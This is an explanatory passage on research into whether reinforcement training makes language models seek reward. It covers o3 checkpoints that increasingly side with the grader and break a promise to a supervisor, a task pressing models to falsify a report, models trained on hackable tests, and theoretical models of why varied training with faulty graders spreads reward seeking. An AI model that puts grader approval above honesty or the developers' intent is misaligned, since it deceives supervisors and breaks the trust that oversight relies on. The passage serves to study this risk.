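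The main experiment used four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's model o3, all without safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their preferences in pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two.

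The researchers then turned to honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its work. The documents presented the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint breaks its promise | Late checkpoint breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
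| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. In the honesty condition, the late checkpoint usually gave up on its task when it expected the grader to reward that. This is close to choosing reward over task completion, as in Turner's definition, though on a narrow set of tasks.

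Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with hackable tests. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the hacks that these models had learned, so the models had probably learned more than a set of tricks. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi did.

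These results are the best evidence so far that reward training can make models care about their graders. They don't show that a grader's approval is a final goal. A model might follow the grader to avoid being changed and so protect some other goal, and the researchers deliberately chose a definition that covers that case too. The experiment also didn't test whether the models would seize control of their reward, as Cohen and colleagues predict a much more advanced agent would.

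The evidence of a rise during training also comes from a single training run. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to reproduce the effect had failed with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its training with automatically graded tasks. The failure suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward seekers. But Højmark and colleagues had needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable results, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. The o3 result therefore shows that the effect is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

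### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

Turner's account of training can also explain how reward seeking might spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. If a trait tends to occur in answers that score well, it becomes more common, even if the grader never checks for it. The paper demonstrates this in a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait correlated with quality still became more common, a negatively correlated trait became less common, and a trait that never appeared could not change in either direction.

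Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its answers, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its success rate, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 27% after one round and about 94% after ten.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explain when training should produce reward seeking. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind of task, whereas finding out what the grader rewards and doing it can work on all of them. In the toy model, reward seeking could prevail over other strategies however rare it was at first, as long as the training was varied enough.

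To see why with a simpler calculation, suppose that a model practises 2,000 times in total, and that its use of a strategy relative to other approaches doubles with every 100 attempts on which the strategy works. Suppose also that reward seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than the special trick for each task.

| Kinds of task | Doublings for each special trick | Doublings for reward seeking | Reward seeking compared with a special trick at the end |
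|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 times rarer |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About equally common |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 33 times more common |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 524 times more common |

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training setups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers train general-purpose models on many kinds of tasks, so this prediction gives a reason for Bostrom's warning that was missing in 2014.

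But doing what the developers intended also works across environments, so variety gives reward seeking no advantage as long as graders reward only what developers want. Reward seeking gains its advantage from faulty graders. If graders reward something the developers didn't want in 5% of the attempts in the example, reward seeking gains one extra doubling over 2,000 attempts. Over 20,000 attempts it gains ten, which makes it about a thousand times more common relative to following the developers' intentions. Repairing the graders would stop that growth but not undo it, because a model that already seeks reward would also get full marks from a perfect grader.
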